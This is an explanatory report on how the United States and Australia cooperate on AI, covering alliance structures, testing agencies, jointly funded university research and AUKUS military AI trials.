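# How the United States and Australia Work Together on AI Research and AI Risk

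## The alliance and the bodies that handle AI in each country

The United States and Australia have been treaty allies since 1952, and they now cooperate on artificial intelligence in research, defence, cyber security and trade. Much of this work concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. American companies build all of these models, and Chinese developers are some months behind, so Australia is a customer of the United States as well as a partner. The two countries cooperate through three security arrangements and about a dozen government bodies, a few of which are new or have been renamed since late 2025. No single agreement covers their cooperation on AI.

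### ANZUS, Five Eyes and AUKUS

Australia, New Zealand and the United States signed the ANZUS treaty in San Francisco on 1 September 1951. Article III of the *Security Treaty between Australia, New Zealand and the United States of America* (Australian Treaty Series, 1952) obliges the parties to consult whenever one of them believes that its territory, independence or security is under threat in the Pacific. Under Article IV, each party accepts that an armed attack on another in the Pacific would endanger its own safety, and declares that it would "act to meet the common danger" in line with its own constitutional processes. The treaty does not specify what action a party must take, and Australian ministers have disagreed about what it requires. According to Australia's ABC Fact Check, foreign minister Julie Bishop claimed that the treaty commits its signatories to come to one another's aid,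 while defence minister David Johnston said it would not commit Australia to an American conflict in the region. The United States suspended its obligations to New Zealand in 1986, as The Strategist's *ANZUS and the fabric of peace in the Pacific* notes, so in practice ANZUS is now an alliance between the United States and Australia.

The treaty has no clause on sharing technology or intelligence, but such sharing developed alongside it. The Australian Embassy's *Defence* page credits the alliance with giving Australia American defence hardware and technology, combined exercises and "vital intelligence capabilities". The two countries' foreign and defence ministers meet regularly at talks called AUSMIN. The most recent reported meeting was in Washington in December 2025.

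Five Eyes is the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Its members can exchange classified material, so they can discuss who is attacking a data centre, or what a hostile state can do with an AI model, in more detail than they can with other friendly governments. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a study for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) treats this as one of Australia's few hard-to-copy assets. She also points to Pine Gap, the installation in central Australia where the United States already trusts Australia to host some of its most sensitive equipment.

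AUKUS, which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021, is the newest of the three. Pillar I covers nuclear-powered submarines. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* describes a plan to rotate British and American boats through Western Australia from 2027, then sell Australia three American submarines in the early 2030s, alongside a new class built with Britain. Pillar II covers advanced technology. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* page lists six fields: "autonomy and artificial intelligence", quantum, cyber, electronic warfare, undersea warfare and hypersonics. The partners have run AI trials under Pillar II.

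The most concrete change under AUKUS is to export control, the legal limits on passing goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The United States certified Australia's export control system as comparable to its own, and Australia became eligible for defence trade without individual licences. The exemption does not cover commercial frontier models, though Merchant wants the Australian government to seek the same treatment for them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, had not yet judged the rest of Pillar II a success or failure in December 2026. Its *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026) credits the pact with useful mechanisms for cooperation and experimentation, and holds that the test will be whether it delivers.

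### The American agencies

Australian AI officials deal most directly with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025. By October 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the phrase more aspirational than accurate. CAISI is still the more convenient abbreviation, since most of the centre's agreements and published tests date from before the change.

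CAISI mainly runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. It leads the government's unclassified evaluations of whether models could help with cyber attacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and developers give it access to American models under voluntary agreements. It also examines Chinese models for security holes, hidden backdoors and foreign influence. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's remit includes representing American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A NIST (2026) briefing from March listed "shape the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" among its focus areas. An Australian official who compares test methods with CAISI is therefore dealing with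 a body instructed to resist some of the rules that Australia might write.

The US centre is also small and unsettled. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the American network ABC News, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The report also said the centre had stopped publishing its research, but that seems too strong for late 2026, since NIST's news page for the centre has an item on a Chinese model released in mid-August and a draft testing guide open for comment until February 2027. Congress made a narrower complaint, about missing reports on how safely certain systems performed.

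Control of the centre is moving too. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into the White House after coordination problems with Commerce. Critics fear that politics or industry pressure will soften the centre's findings, while others expect the move to bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. In June, the House Science Committee approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without a statute, an administration can rename or reorganise the centre, much as Lutnick did.

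The Commerce Department tests AI models, but it also licenses exports of advanced chips and promotes sales of both, which is an awkward combination. It is setting up what the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) page describes as the main national gateway for selling American AI abroad. The State Department handles diplomacy. The Secretary of State takes part in AUSMIN, and in November 2024 State and Commerce hosted the first meeting, in San Francisco, of the group now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The group is made up of government testing bodies, and Australia is a founding member.

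Research money comes largely from other bodies, such as the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds proposals from scientists across the United States. NSF's *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of AI research.

Australia's usual US partners on security are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and protects civilian networks; the National Security Agency, which handles signals intelligence and protects classified systems; and the FBI, which investigates. A June 2026 executive order, summarised in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed the relevant agencies to prioritise defending national security, military and civilian government systems as part of its AI programme.

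### The Australian agencies

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The government announced it in the National AI Plan of December 2025 and gave it three goals: to analyse and test new AI models, to support regulators when harms appear, and to shape AI development and international rules in Australia's interests. The institute informs and advises, while existing regulators enforce the laws on privacy, consumer protection, online safety and discrimination. It takes part in the International Network's joint tests and works with frontier AI companies under memorandums of understanding (MoUs), written statements of shared intent that normally create no legal duty.

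The Office of AI is newer than the institute and closer to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who set it up in his own department on 15 July 2026. Until then, ministers had dealt with AI "issue by issue, sector by sector", in his words as quoted in The Daily Aus' *Prime Minister says he is setting up an “Office of AI”*. The office coordinates across government and is drafting mandatory standards, including energy and water requirements for large AI data centres and copyright protections for Australian creators, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page. An American company planning a data centre in Australia therefore has more at stake with the office than with the institute, which studies models.

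CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, is a technical partner of the institute and the natural counterpart of the National Science Foundation in joint funding. The match is loose because CSIRO's own scientists do its research, while the foundation mostly funds research by others. The Defence Science and Technology Group, the research arm of the Department of Defence, handles military research and does much of the Australian scientific work on AI under AUKUS.

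The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) handles both foreign signals intelligence and national cyber security, which the United States splits between several agencies. It too advises the AI Safety Institute on technical questions, and it has by far the most money of the group. Its REDSPICE programme, launched in 2022 to expand Australia's offensive and defensive cyber capability, is worth A$9.9 billion over ten years, which per year is roughly 130 times the institute's A$7.5 million. REDSPICE covers much more than AI, so the ratio is a poor guide to spending on model testing, but it helps explain why Merchant thinks Australia can best contribute to evaluation through security work that draws on ASD's skills.

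### Who holds what

Merchant's figures show that AI is concentrated in the United States and China. In 2024 the two countries released 73 leading AI models between them, while the rest of the world, including Australia, released 13. They also host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity. *The Wedding Photo in Beijing*, a 2026 commentary by the doctoral researcher Muhammad Amir for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, cites an estimate that the United States alone controls about 74% of AI supercomputing capacity.

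Australia does not seem able to spend enough to develop its own frontier AI models. The most detailed Australian proposal for home-grown AI would spend up to A$5 billion over five years on government-owned facilities. Merchant compares that with an estimate of around US$500 billion for developing frontier models, which makes the Australian plan less than 1% of the cost. The cost keeps rising because the computing power used in frontier training doubles about every six months. The Lowy Institute's *Australia’s AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, by Vikas Kumar, reaches the same conclusion about frontier models and recommends that Australia build strength in selected other parts of the AI industry.

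Australia still needs computing power even if it never trains such a model, because running a trained model to answer requests, called inference, also takes processors. Most of the investment in Australian data centres comes from American cloud companies. By Merchant's count, those companies have disclosed commitments of about US$16.5 billion in Australia, compared with US$18.1 billion in Japan and US$36.2 billion in India. A much larger figure that also circulates, more than A$100 billion, is what the commitments secured by the Australian government could grow into. The Daily Aus reported that Anthropic's separate A$21.6 billion plan depends on clarity about copyright. The money is for buildings and chips in Australia, but American companies will own or operate much of what goes inside. Amazon Web Services will even run the cloud platform for Australia's top-secret material, due in 2027.

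In return Australia has things the United States wants:

- **Minerals.** China produces about 98% of the world's gallium, used in making semiconductors, and processes about 90% of its rare earths. Australia can mine and increasingly refine both outside Chinese control.
- **Land and energy.** New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection. Australia has open land and strong sun.
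- **Research talent.** Merchant rates Australia as strong in research and weaker at turning it into products.
- **Intelligence ties.** Five Eyes membership lets Australians take part in classified work on AI threats.

Whether this gives Australia bargaining power is disputed. Merchant argues that it could, with investment, but that none of the assets she examines (minerals, computing sites and security testing) provides the leverage Australia needs today. She would have Australia accept dependence on the United States and negotiate its terms. Amir objects that cooperation without control of infrastructure is "dependency under a better name". He wants Australia to treat domestic computing capacity as critical infrastructure and bargain as a bloc with countries such as Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Merchant is more convincing on self-sufficiency, since an Australian-owned data centre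 would still run on American-designed chips. But Amir's doubt about her remedy is harder to dismiss, because it relies on Washington keeping its agreements.

### How binding the cooperation is

The dealings between the two countries fall into four kinds, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Kind of cooperation | Usual form | Normal legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research | Parallel or shared grants; project contracts | Grant terms bind the recipients; neither government owes a further round |
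| Joint testing and advice | Shared evaluations; co-signed security guidance | Voluntary, for the agencies and for the readers of the advice |
| Access to technology | Export licences and exemptions; contracts with companies | Enforceable in law, but each government can change its own rules |
| Shared political commitments | Declarations, MoUs and bilateral deals | Normally none |

The law has its strongest effect on access to AI models, where the United States holds most of the power. In June 2026 a US directive suspended access to two Anthropic models for all foreign nationals, including Australians, and Anthropic responded by suspending access for everyone. The ANZUS defence treaty did not protect Australians' access, because it creates duties to consult and to act against armed attack but no right to buy software.

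Political commitments are easier to sign and easier to drop. In October 2025 the two leaders promised a Technology Prosperity Deal, an American template for cooperation on AI, quantum and other technologies, but negotiators had not finished it by August 2026. The United States tied the British version to progress on unrelated trade issues, which left Washington free to suspend it as a punishment. For that reason, Merchant wants Australia's deal to stand alone. She still thinks a non-binding text is worth having, arguing that it is politically damaging for a government to cut off a partner whose value it has publicly affirmed. That damage is hard to estimate in advance, and it would be smallest in the case Australia has most reason to fear, where Washington believes its own security requires cutting Australia off.

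## Jointly funded university research

Three programmes have put public money from both countries into joint AI research at universities. The first is a partnership on responsible AI between the two countries' science agencies, NSF and CSIRO. The second, AI-ENGAGE, is a farming programme that also includes India and Japan. The third, AUSMURI, added Australian teams to Pentagon grants. All three have closed to new applications, though some projects are still running. In each programme, an American agency ran the scientific review and each government paid for its own country's researchers.

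### The NSF and CSIRO programme

In 2022 the two agencies invited joint teams to propose work on "responsible and equitable AI". In NSF's *Announcing Collaboration Opportunities in Responsible and Equitable AI*, "responsible" means ethical development in a broad sense, including fairness, transparency, privacy and auditing. "Equitable" covers preventing discrimination and unintended harm, but also bringing more people from disadvantaged groups into AI research, which became a politically awkward aim in Washington three years later. An application went through five steps:

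1. An American and an Australian team wrote one research plan with two budgets. The Americans could ask for up to US$600,000 over three years and the Australians for up to A$850,000. Teams working together for the first time would normally ask for half that or less.
2. The team sent the plan to CSIRO by 1 September 2022. CSIRO checked that it fitted one of its "Missions", which are large research programmes on national problems, and replied by 23 September. NSF would not review a proposal that lacked CSIRO's letter of approval.
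3. The American university submitted the full proposal to NSF by 17 October. Australians could not apply to NSF themselves.
4. NSF ran its usual merit review with CSIRO staff as observers. CSIRO's own guidelines also mention reviewers appointed by both agencies, so CSIRO may have had somewhat more say than NSF's letter implies.
5. NSF paid the American researchers. CSIRO signed a separate contract with the lead Australian institution, after any further checks it wanted to make.

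The Australian grants covered salaries, fieldwork and specialised equipment, but not student stipends, teaching relief or overheads (CSIRO, 2022), so universities had to pay part of the cost themselves.

NSF put US$1.8 million and the Australian side A$2.3 million into the first three projects, announced in February 2023. Three more projects followed in November. CSIRO's *NSF AI Research* gives a combined total of A$9.6 million for the six and lists no awards after 2023. That total, spread over three years, is only slightly more than Australia's AI Safety Institute costs in one. The projects were also a minor part of the agencies' wider partnership, which included a A$100 million Global Centers initiative in the same period, according to CSIRO's *Brains trust*. CSIRO expected teams to finish within three years of signing, so most of the six projects should be ending about now unless the agencies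 have extended them.

### One award, from call to paper

One of the first three awards went to the project "Understanding Bias in AI Models for the Prediction of Infectious Disease Spread". UNSW (2023) reported A$844,854 for the Australian half, almost the maximum. The American half, at Emory, Arizona State and George Mason universities, must have received about US$600,000, since the three awards totalled US$1.8 million and none could exceed the cap.

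The project starts from a weakness in epidemic data. AI models that forecast outbreaks learn from reported cases, and some people are much less likely than others to report. A construction worker without paid sick leave, for example, has a good reason not to report a fever. Officials who rely on a model trained on such reports may send too few tests and vaccines to places where many cases go unreported.

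Two papers from 2026 are examples of the research this money funded. The first, *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026), used language models to simulate which people report flu symptoms. The researchers described a person to four small open models by age, race, gender, education and income, then asked whether that person would get tested and report symptoms. They asked each question at least five times and used the stored answers to set the decisions of simulated residents of downtown Atlanta and San Francisco during an outbreak.

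The mean reporting rate was about 65% in both cities. Income accounted for about 20% of the variation in the models' predictions and education for about 17%, while age, race and gender each accounted for less than 1%. The income and education gradients ran in the same direction as in an American survey of vaccine intentions, which is some evidence that the models had picked up a real pattern. The overall reporting rate is much less trustworthy, because changing the context in the prompt shifted a city's rate by 25–35%. A health department could therefore use the simulation to guess which groups are missing from its data, but not how many people are missing. The team also warns that the models may repeat stereotypes about the groups they imitate.

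The second paper, *Inferring Locations and Correcting Bias in Infectious Disease Data Using Human Mobility* (Tucker, Stone and colleagues, 2026), presented in California in November, tries to infer where the missing cases occurred. The researchers estimate that doctors and laboratories report and genetically sequence fewer than one in a thousand COVID-19 infections. They ran the sequenced cases through outbreaker2, an existing program that uses genetic differences and dates to infer who infected whom and estimate how many unseen infections lie between two known ones.

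The team used mobile phone travel data to locate those unseen infections. Their method treats two counties as closely linked when residents of both tend to visit the same places. For each place, it multiplies the share of county A's travellers who go there by the share of that place's visitors who come from county B, then adds up the results. An algorithm called belief propagation carries these probabilities along the tree of infections, starting from the cases with known locations, and assigns each unseen case its most likely location.

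This worked well on 40 simulated outbreaks, in which the researchers knew the true answer and had made richer people more likely to report. They scored each map by cross-entropy, which measures how badly a predicted distribution fits the real one, so lower is better. The raw reports scored between 6.3 and 7.8 on average, depending on how contagious the disease was. A map based only on population scored between 6.1 and 7.5, and the best version of the reconstruction scored between 3.8 and 4.3.

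The results on real data are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The team used 1,437 virus genomes from the US state of Georgia, 41% of them from a county with 1.4% of the state's people, and treated *New York Times* case counts as the closest available approximation of the truth. The reconstruction improved on the raw data for five of six virus lineages. It was slightly worse for the sixth, BA.2, although the paper's text reports an improvement for all six. The paper's average improvement of 16.1% matches the average for the other five lineages alone, and including BA.2 lowers it to about 13%.

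More seriously, the plain population map beat the reconstruction for five of the six lineages, so an official in Georgia would usually have done better with census data. This may be because the team designed the method for the start of an outbreak, whereas these lineages had circulated for four to nine months, long enough for cases to spread roughly in line with population.

### AI-ENGAGE

The Quad is a diplomatic partnership of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. The four countries' research agencies signed a memorandum of cooperation on AI-ENGAGE in 2024, and NSF agreed to manage the review. NSF's *Special Guidelines for Submitting Joint Proposals under the Quad AI-ENGAGE Collaborative Research* required each team to have members from at least three of the countries and gave priority to teams from all four. Each team wrote one proposal and filed copies with its members' national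 agencies in January 2025, and the proposal went through a single review.

Funding differed among the programme's four countries. American researchers could request up to US$400,000, Japanese researchers up to 60 million yen and Indian researchers up to 30 million rupees. Australia set aside no new grants for the programme. Its researchers could request no direct funding and had to apply to existing schemes instead. *CSIRO and Quad partners to revolutionise agriculture in Indo Pacific Region* (Robertson, 2024) identifies these as funds to host foreign researchers in Australia or CSIRO's Industry PhD Program.

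The partners accepted six of 46 proposals, according to the Japanese funding agency JST (2026). Work began on 1 October 2025 and should run until September 2028. NSF is contributing about US$2.4 million and says the other three countries are contributing a combined US$4 million, but it doesn't give a separate figure for Australia.

Australians take part in five of the six projects, according to CSIRO's *AI projects for future ready agriculture under Quad initiative* (2026). The University of Southern Queensland will run field trials of a system that estimates soybean yields and spots fallen plants. A University of Melbourne researcher is working on detecting disease in apple orchards from thermal and multi-spectral images, and the University of Adelaide is helping to measure the traits of strawberries and other crops for breeders. The sixth project, on wheat, has no Australian team.

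AI-ENGAGE also continued after a change of president. Joe Biden hosted the summit that celebrated its launch, and NSF announced the awards under Donald Trump, describing them as advancing "the administration's goals of boosting national productivity". Research on crop yields was probably easier to continue under the new administration than research on equity would have been.

### AUSMURI

The Pentagon's Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, or MURI, funds teams drawn from several universities and disciplines. AUSMURI funded Australian universities that joined those teams. Each year Australia's Department of Defence chose one topic from the Pentagon's list, and an Australian university could join a bid on it led by an American university. If the Pentagon approved the bid, the Australian university could apply to its own government for up to A$1 million a year for three years, under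 the rules in *Australia-US International Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (AUSMURI)*, an Australian government grants page. Australian Defence therefore got an American partner and a completed review, but it could fund only teams the Pentagon had already picked.

At least two of the grants involved AI or autonomous systems. GrantConnect's *Grant Award View* (2021), an entry in the Australian government's grants register, records A$2,999,753 for a University of Melbourne project on "cyber autonomy through robust learning and effective human/bot teaming". Defence Connect listed the project's partners as Macquarie University, the University of Newcastle and the University of Wisconsin. The grant ran until December 2024. The other grant, also led in Australia by Melbourne, funded research on how machines perceive their surroundings and navigate. According to GrantConnect's *Grant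 Award View* (2020), it grew from A$3.3 million to A$5 million and ended in February 2025.

Other AUSMURI funding had little to do with AI. Defence Science and Technology Group's *AUSMURI 2022 Opportunity Announced* set that year's topic as attention control in humans, with the aim of finding training methods to improve it. The whole programme was worth A$25 million over nine years. Defence Science and Technology Group's *Australia–US Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative Program* lists it as "no longer open" following the creation of the Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator, a newer defence innovation body that now manages the remaining contracts.

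### How much of the work reduces risk

Most of the funded work applies AI to practical problems. All six AI-ENGAGE projects apply it to farming. The two AUSMURI projects were aimed at military capability, although "robust learning" (making a system work reliably under attack or in unfamiliar conditions) is also a safety problem.

The NSF and CSIRO programme comes closest to risk reduction, but only two of its six projects mainly study faults in AI itself, judging by their titles and stated aims. These are the disease-bias project and one on making graph models, which represent networks of connected things, easier to interpret. Two others build fairness into a particular use, one in allocating water, vaccines and refuelling stations and the other in assembling scientific teams for crises. The last two apply responsible AI to energy systems and climate change.

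If the six projects were of similar size, the two on AI's own faults cost the two countries about A$3 million in total. Even if the entire NSF and CSIRO programme counted as risk reduction, risk reduction would still make up well under half of the money described here. These projects deal with unfair or unreliable predictions, and none has the stated aim of testing whether frontier AI could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Australian work on those questions depends more on government testers and on private support such as Anthropic's research credits for Australian institutes.

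### American funding conditions since 2025

In March 2025 US officials sent a questionnaire to Australian researchers who had American government funding, to check that the money served the new administration's policies. The questions covered links with China and diversity programmes, among other subjects. The Group of Eight, which represents Australia's large research universities, expressed alarm and urged the Australian government to join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme.

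The questionnaire mattered most to Australians paid directly by an American agency. Split funding gives teams in the joint programmes some protection, because the US government cannot cancel a CSIRO grant. It can still cancel the American half of a project, which would leave the Australian team with its salaries but no partner, and perhaps no access to the partner's data.

NSF sent its first notices cancelling grants on 18 April 2025, giving the reason as "not aligned with agency priorities" (Seger, 2025, *NSF Continues Grant Terminations; Director Resigns*). Its director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, who had announced the Australian AI awards and helped to launch AI-ENGAGE, resigned six days later. Some researchers challenged the cancellations in court, and in June 2025 a federal court in California issued a preliminary injunction over terminated awards.

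The NSF and CSIRO programme looks exposed to this kind of review. Its call mentioned equity in the title, and CSIRO required Australian applicants to show that they had considered "diversity, equity and inclusion". Grant Witness (2026), which tracks cancelled American grants, thinks a termination in May 2026 was aimed at such topics. The disease-bias team was still publishing in November 2026, so at least that collaboration has lasted. But NSF seems very unlikely to reissue the 2022 call in the same words. A successor would need a different justification, and the most obvious source is the promised Technology Prosperity Deal.

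Concerns about research security also put pressure on joint projects. In April 2026 NSF suspended 18 grants at the University of California, Berkeley, saying that researchers had not adequately disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Grant Witness notes that the grants cover a wide range of subjects and suspects that the real target is the University of California, whose staff had successfully challenged earlier grant terminations. None of the 18 grants has a known Australian link, but UCLA, part of the same university system, is an American lead on the NSF and CSIRO project about scientific teams.

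NSF's disclosure rules applied to Australian researchers before 2025. Its 2022 call required Australian investigators to declare their other current and pending funding, even though NSF would not fund them. For AI-ENGAGE, NSF dropped that requirement for foreign partners but still asked for their biographies and lists of their collaborators.

The US government has a reasonable case for wanting to know who else pays for the research it supports, particularly in a field where it is competing with China. But researchers move between countries, including to China. One researcher who worked on the disease-reporting simulation was on the UNSW team when it won the grant in 2023, and by 2026 was working at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou), in mainland China. Disclosure would reveal that link, whereas a ban on Chinese affiliations would have forced the team to drop a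 founding member or give up the American money.

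## Military AI trials under AUKUS

The AUKUS partners began testing military AI together in 2023, with government scientists and soldiers doing most of the work. They have described three early trials in some detail, one at Upavon in England, one at Cultana in South Australia and one at a US Army exercise. The governments called all three successful but published no success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how well the AI worked.

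### Upavon, April 2023

The first trial was meant to test whether AI-equipped machines from three armed forces could work as one group. About 70 Australian, British and American personnel took part, according to EX2's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial*. The Australians came from the Army, the Defence Science and Technology Group and two suppliers, Boeing Defence Australia and Insitu Australia. The equipment included a Blue Bear Ghost fixed-wing drone, a Viking robotic ground vehicle and several armoured vehicles, among them a Challenger 2 tank, according to Savage's *UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI trial*.

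The UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* describes the machines as a "collaborative swarm" that shared the job of finding and following military vehicles in conditions meant to resemble real ones. The partners also tried moving AI models between different countries' drones and retraining models in flight, both of which were new to them.

Retraining in flight addresses a common weakness of image-recognition systems. Engineers usually train a model on the ground and don't change it once it is loaded onto the aircraft, so a drone that meets unfamiliar terrain or an unfamiliar vehicle may keep making the same mistake until someone can replace the model. At Upavon the partners updated models "at the edge", meaning on or near the machines using them instead of in a distant data centre. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate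 advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) lists this among several world firsts. But the partners did not publish detection rates from before and after the retraining, so it isn't clear that the updated models were better.

### TORVICE, September and October 2023

After the Upavon trial, which tested cooperation, the second trial tested what happens when someone interferes with robotic vehicles. Called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in Contested Environments (TORVICE), it ran from 4 September to 5 October 2023 at the Cultana Training Area, according to Savage (2024). Britain sent two Viking ground vehicles. The United States sent a Jeep and two Ford Raptors fitted with a self-driving system developed by the US Army. None of the vehicles carried weapons.

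The countries divided the work so that Australia played the attacker. The British and American vehicles carried out missions such as checking a route, and Australian scientists meanwhile subjected them to three kinds of interference:

- electronic warfare, which disrupts radio signals and so can cut a vehicle off from its operators;
- lasers, which can disrupt optical sensors;
- attacks on positioning, navigation and timing, including GPS, which a vehicle needs in order to know where it is.

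The scientists wanted to know whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected to their network (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, called the work "rigorous red teaming", which means attacking one's own system to find its faults before an enemy does.

The UK government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" and says that the outcomes will make the systems more resilient. The partners did not release the number of missions, the share that the vehicles completed, or the type of interference that did the most harm. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a list of what stops an allied robot would be useful to an enemy. But the public cannot tell whether the vehicles coped or whether they mostly failed and the scientists learned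 a lot, and either could fairly count as a success for a trial meant to find weaknesses.

### Project Convergence, 2024

The partners then took their Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) to Project Convergence, an American-led exercise for testing new military technology with allies. This was a harder test of cooperation than the Upavon trial because the AI had to work inside a large exercise, to which Britain alone sent about 500 soldiers.

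Drones from the three countries flew in the same airspace and shared what they detected, while a joint team on the ground retrained AI models and loaded them onto the aircraft. A plug-in for the Tactical Assault Kit, a map application, passed information between the three countries' systems. Before an Australian drone carried out a simulated strike, a human "AI officer" had to check the AI's finding and approve the action, according to GPS World's *AUKUS conducts trials for autonomous, AI-enabled sensing systems*.

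The plug-in is the most concrete result, because the US Air Force Research Laboratory planned to distribute it more widely afterwards. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* also says the AI reduced the time needed to identify targets and describes the exchange of data and control between the three countries as "seamless", but it gives no times or error rates. The partners also did not report how often the AI officer rejected a finding, which would help show whether the human check had any effect.

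### Interchangeable models

Sablon said the technical aim of these RAAIT trials is to let the partners combine any country's data, model or vehicle with any other's. A British drone could, for example, run an American model trained on Australian images. Previously, each country collected its own data, trained its own models and ran them on its own vehicles.

Interoperability only requires different systems to work together and exchange information. Interchangeability is more ambitious because it requires their parts to be able to replace one another. Suppose each of the three AUKUS countries brings one dataset, one model and one type of drone. Developing them separately gives three working combinations, while full interchangeability gives 27, even without pooling the datasets.

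The main benefit is probably better data. A model trained only on data from American operations may do badly in places or against equipment that American forces rarely encounter. In Australian Department of Defence (2024), Sablon says the coalition is stronger because it no longer trains its systems "based solely on US operational data". Providing data also gives Australia a way to contribute in a field where it can't match American spending.

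Interchangeability makes testing harder, though. A model that works with one drone's camera may do worse with another's, so success with one combination is only weak evidence about the other 26. A flaw in a shared model would also affect all three forces at once, whereas separate national models would be less likely to fail in the same way. The partners have released no accuracy figures for any combination. Project Convergence didn't establish how well the combinations work either, since GPS World describes an AI "ecosystem" for sharing data as something the partners hope to build one day.

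### The export exemption

American law classes military equipment and related technical data as "defense articles", which normally need a State Department licence under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations before they can be sent to Australia. Congress provided for an exemption from this requirement in a December 2023 law, and it took effect on 1 September 2024, after the US government found Australian and British export controls comparable to its own. Australia also passed the Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024, whose offences began to apply in March 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs.

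All three trials took place before the exemption, so it was not a precondition for running experiments. It should matter more for what comes afterwards, when companies need to exchange designs, parts and software repeatedly. Under US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), the final version of the rule, a transfer needs no licence if it meets three main conditions:

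1. It takes place within the physical territory of Australia, Britain and the United States.
2. Everyone involved is eligible, which for an Australian company means enrolling as an "Authorized User".
3. The item is not on the Excluded Technology List.

More than 700 Australian and British organisations have enrolled, and they can exchange classified items if they meet the security rules. However, an Australian company that builds something from exempted American data still needs US government permission to send it to a fourth country. The final rule added a separate exemption for some transfers that support the three countries' armed forces, after companies complained that they couldn't support troops deployed abroad.

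The exclusions matter a good deal for AI and autonomy. The US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2024) shows that officials shortened parts of the draft list before the exemption began. They dropped a separate exclusion for source code and loosened a restriction on drone flight-control systems, and both changes help joint software work. They kept classified electronic countermeasures on the list and added classified payloads and classified techniques for making underwater drones harder to detect. Research like TORVICE, which studies how machines withstand electronic attack, could therefore still need a licence if it involves classified equipment.

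According to State Department figures cited by Squire Patton Boggs, the list of excluded items kept only about 18% of relevant requests outside the exemption during a sample period. That is good for ordinary trade, but the figure counts each request equally, and the excluded items are the sensitive ones that partners in an advanced technology pact might most want to share. Companies can still apply for a licence to export these items. The law sets target times of 30 days for applications linked to government-to-government agreements and 45 days for others.

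The licence exemption also leaves out Foreign Military Sales, the main way Australia buys American weapons, in which the US government acts as the seller. A State Department official testified in 2023 that the "vast majority" of defence trade between the two countries went through these sales. The department told the Congressional Research Service (2026) in January that it was not changing the process for Australia or Britain.

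The US State Department left the list of exclusions unchanged in its final rule but promised to review it every year for the first five years, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*. At a meeting in May 2026, the three defence ministers committed to narrowing the list. Squire Patton Boggs found after the meeting that no amendment had yet been made.

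### What Pillar II produced in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 2025 review of AUKUS left Australia unsure for months whether the Trump administration would keep the pact. The administration kept it, and Trump ordered the partners to go "full steam ahead". Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said in May 2026 that the review had only strengthened the partnership. In their joint statement of 11 December 2025, *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ Meeting* (Australian Defence Ministers, 2025), the ministers did not mention the review, but they said Pillar II would focus particularly on "near-term warfighting objectives". The Australian Department of Defence now uses the same phrase to describe Pillar II's mission.

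At Exercise Talisman Sabre in Australia in July 2025, the AUKUS partners used RAAIT technology on air, land and sea vehicles in a simulated response to an amphibious landing. In March 2026 they tested drones and data-sharing on Salisbury Plain in England, where a shared command hub let them exchange mission and sensor data almost immediately.

The strongest example of AI on equipment already in service also comes from Talisman Sabre. The partners put jointly developed algorithms on an Australian P-8A, a crewed maritime patrol aircraft, for the first time. The algorithms analyse sound from floating sensors to help find submarines, and the Australian Department of Defence says they do this faster than human operators could alone. The department doesn't report how much faster they are, how many false alarms they produce, or whether crews now use them routinely.

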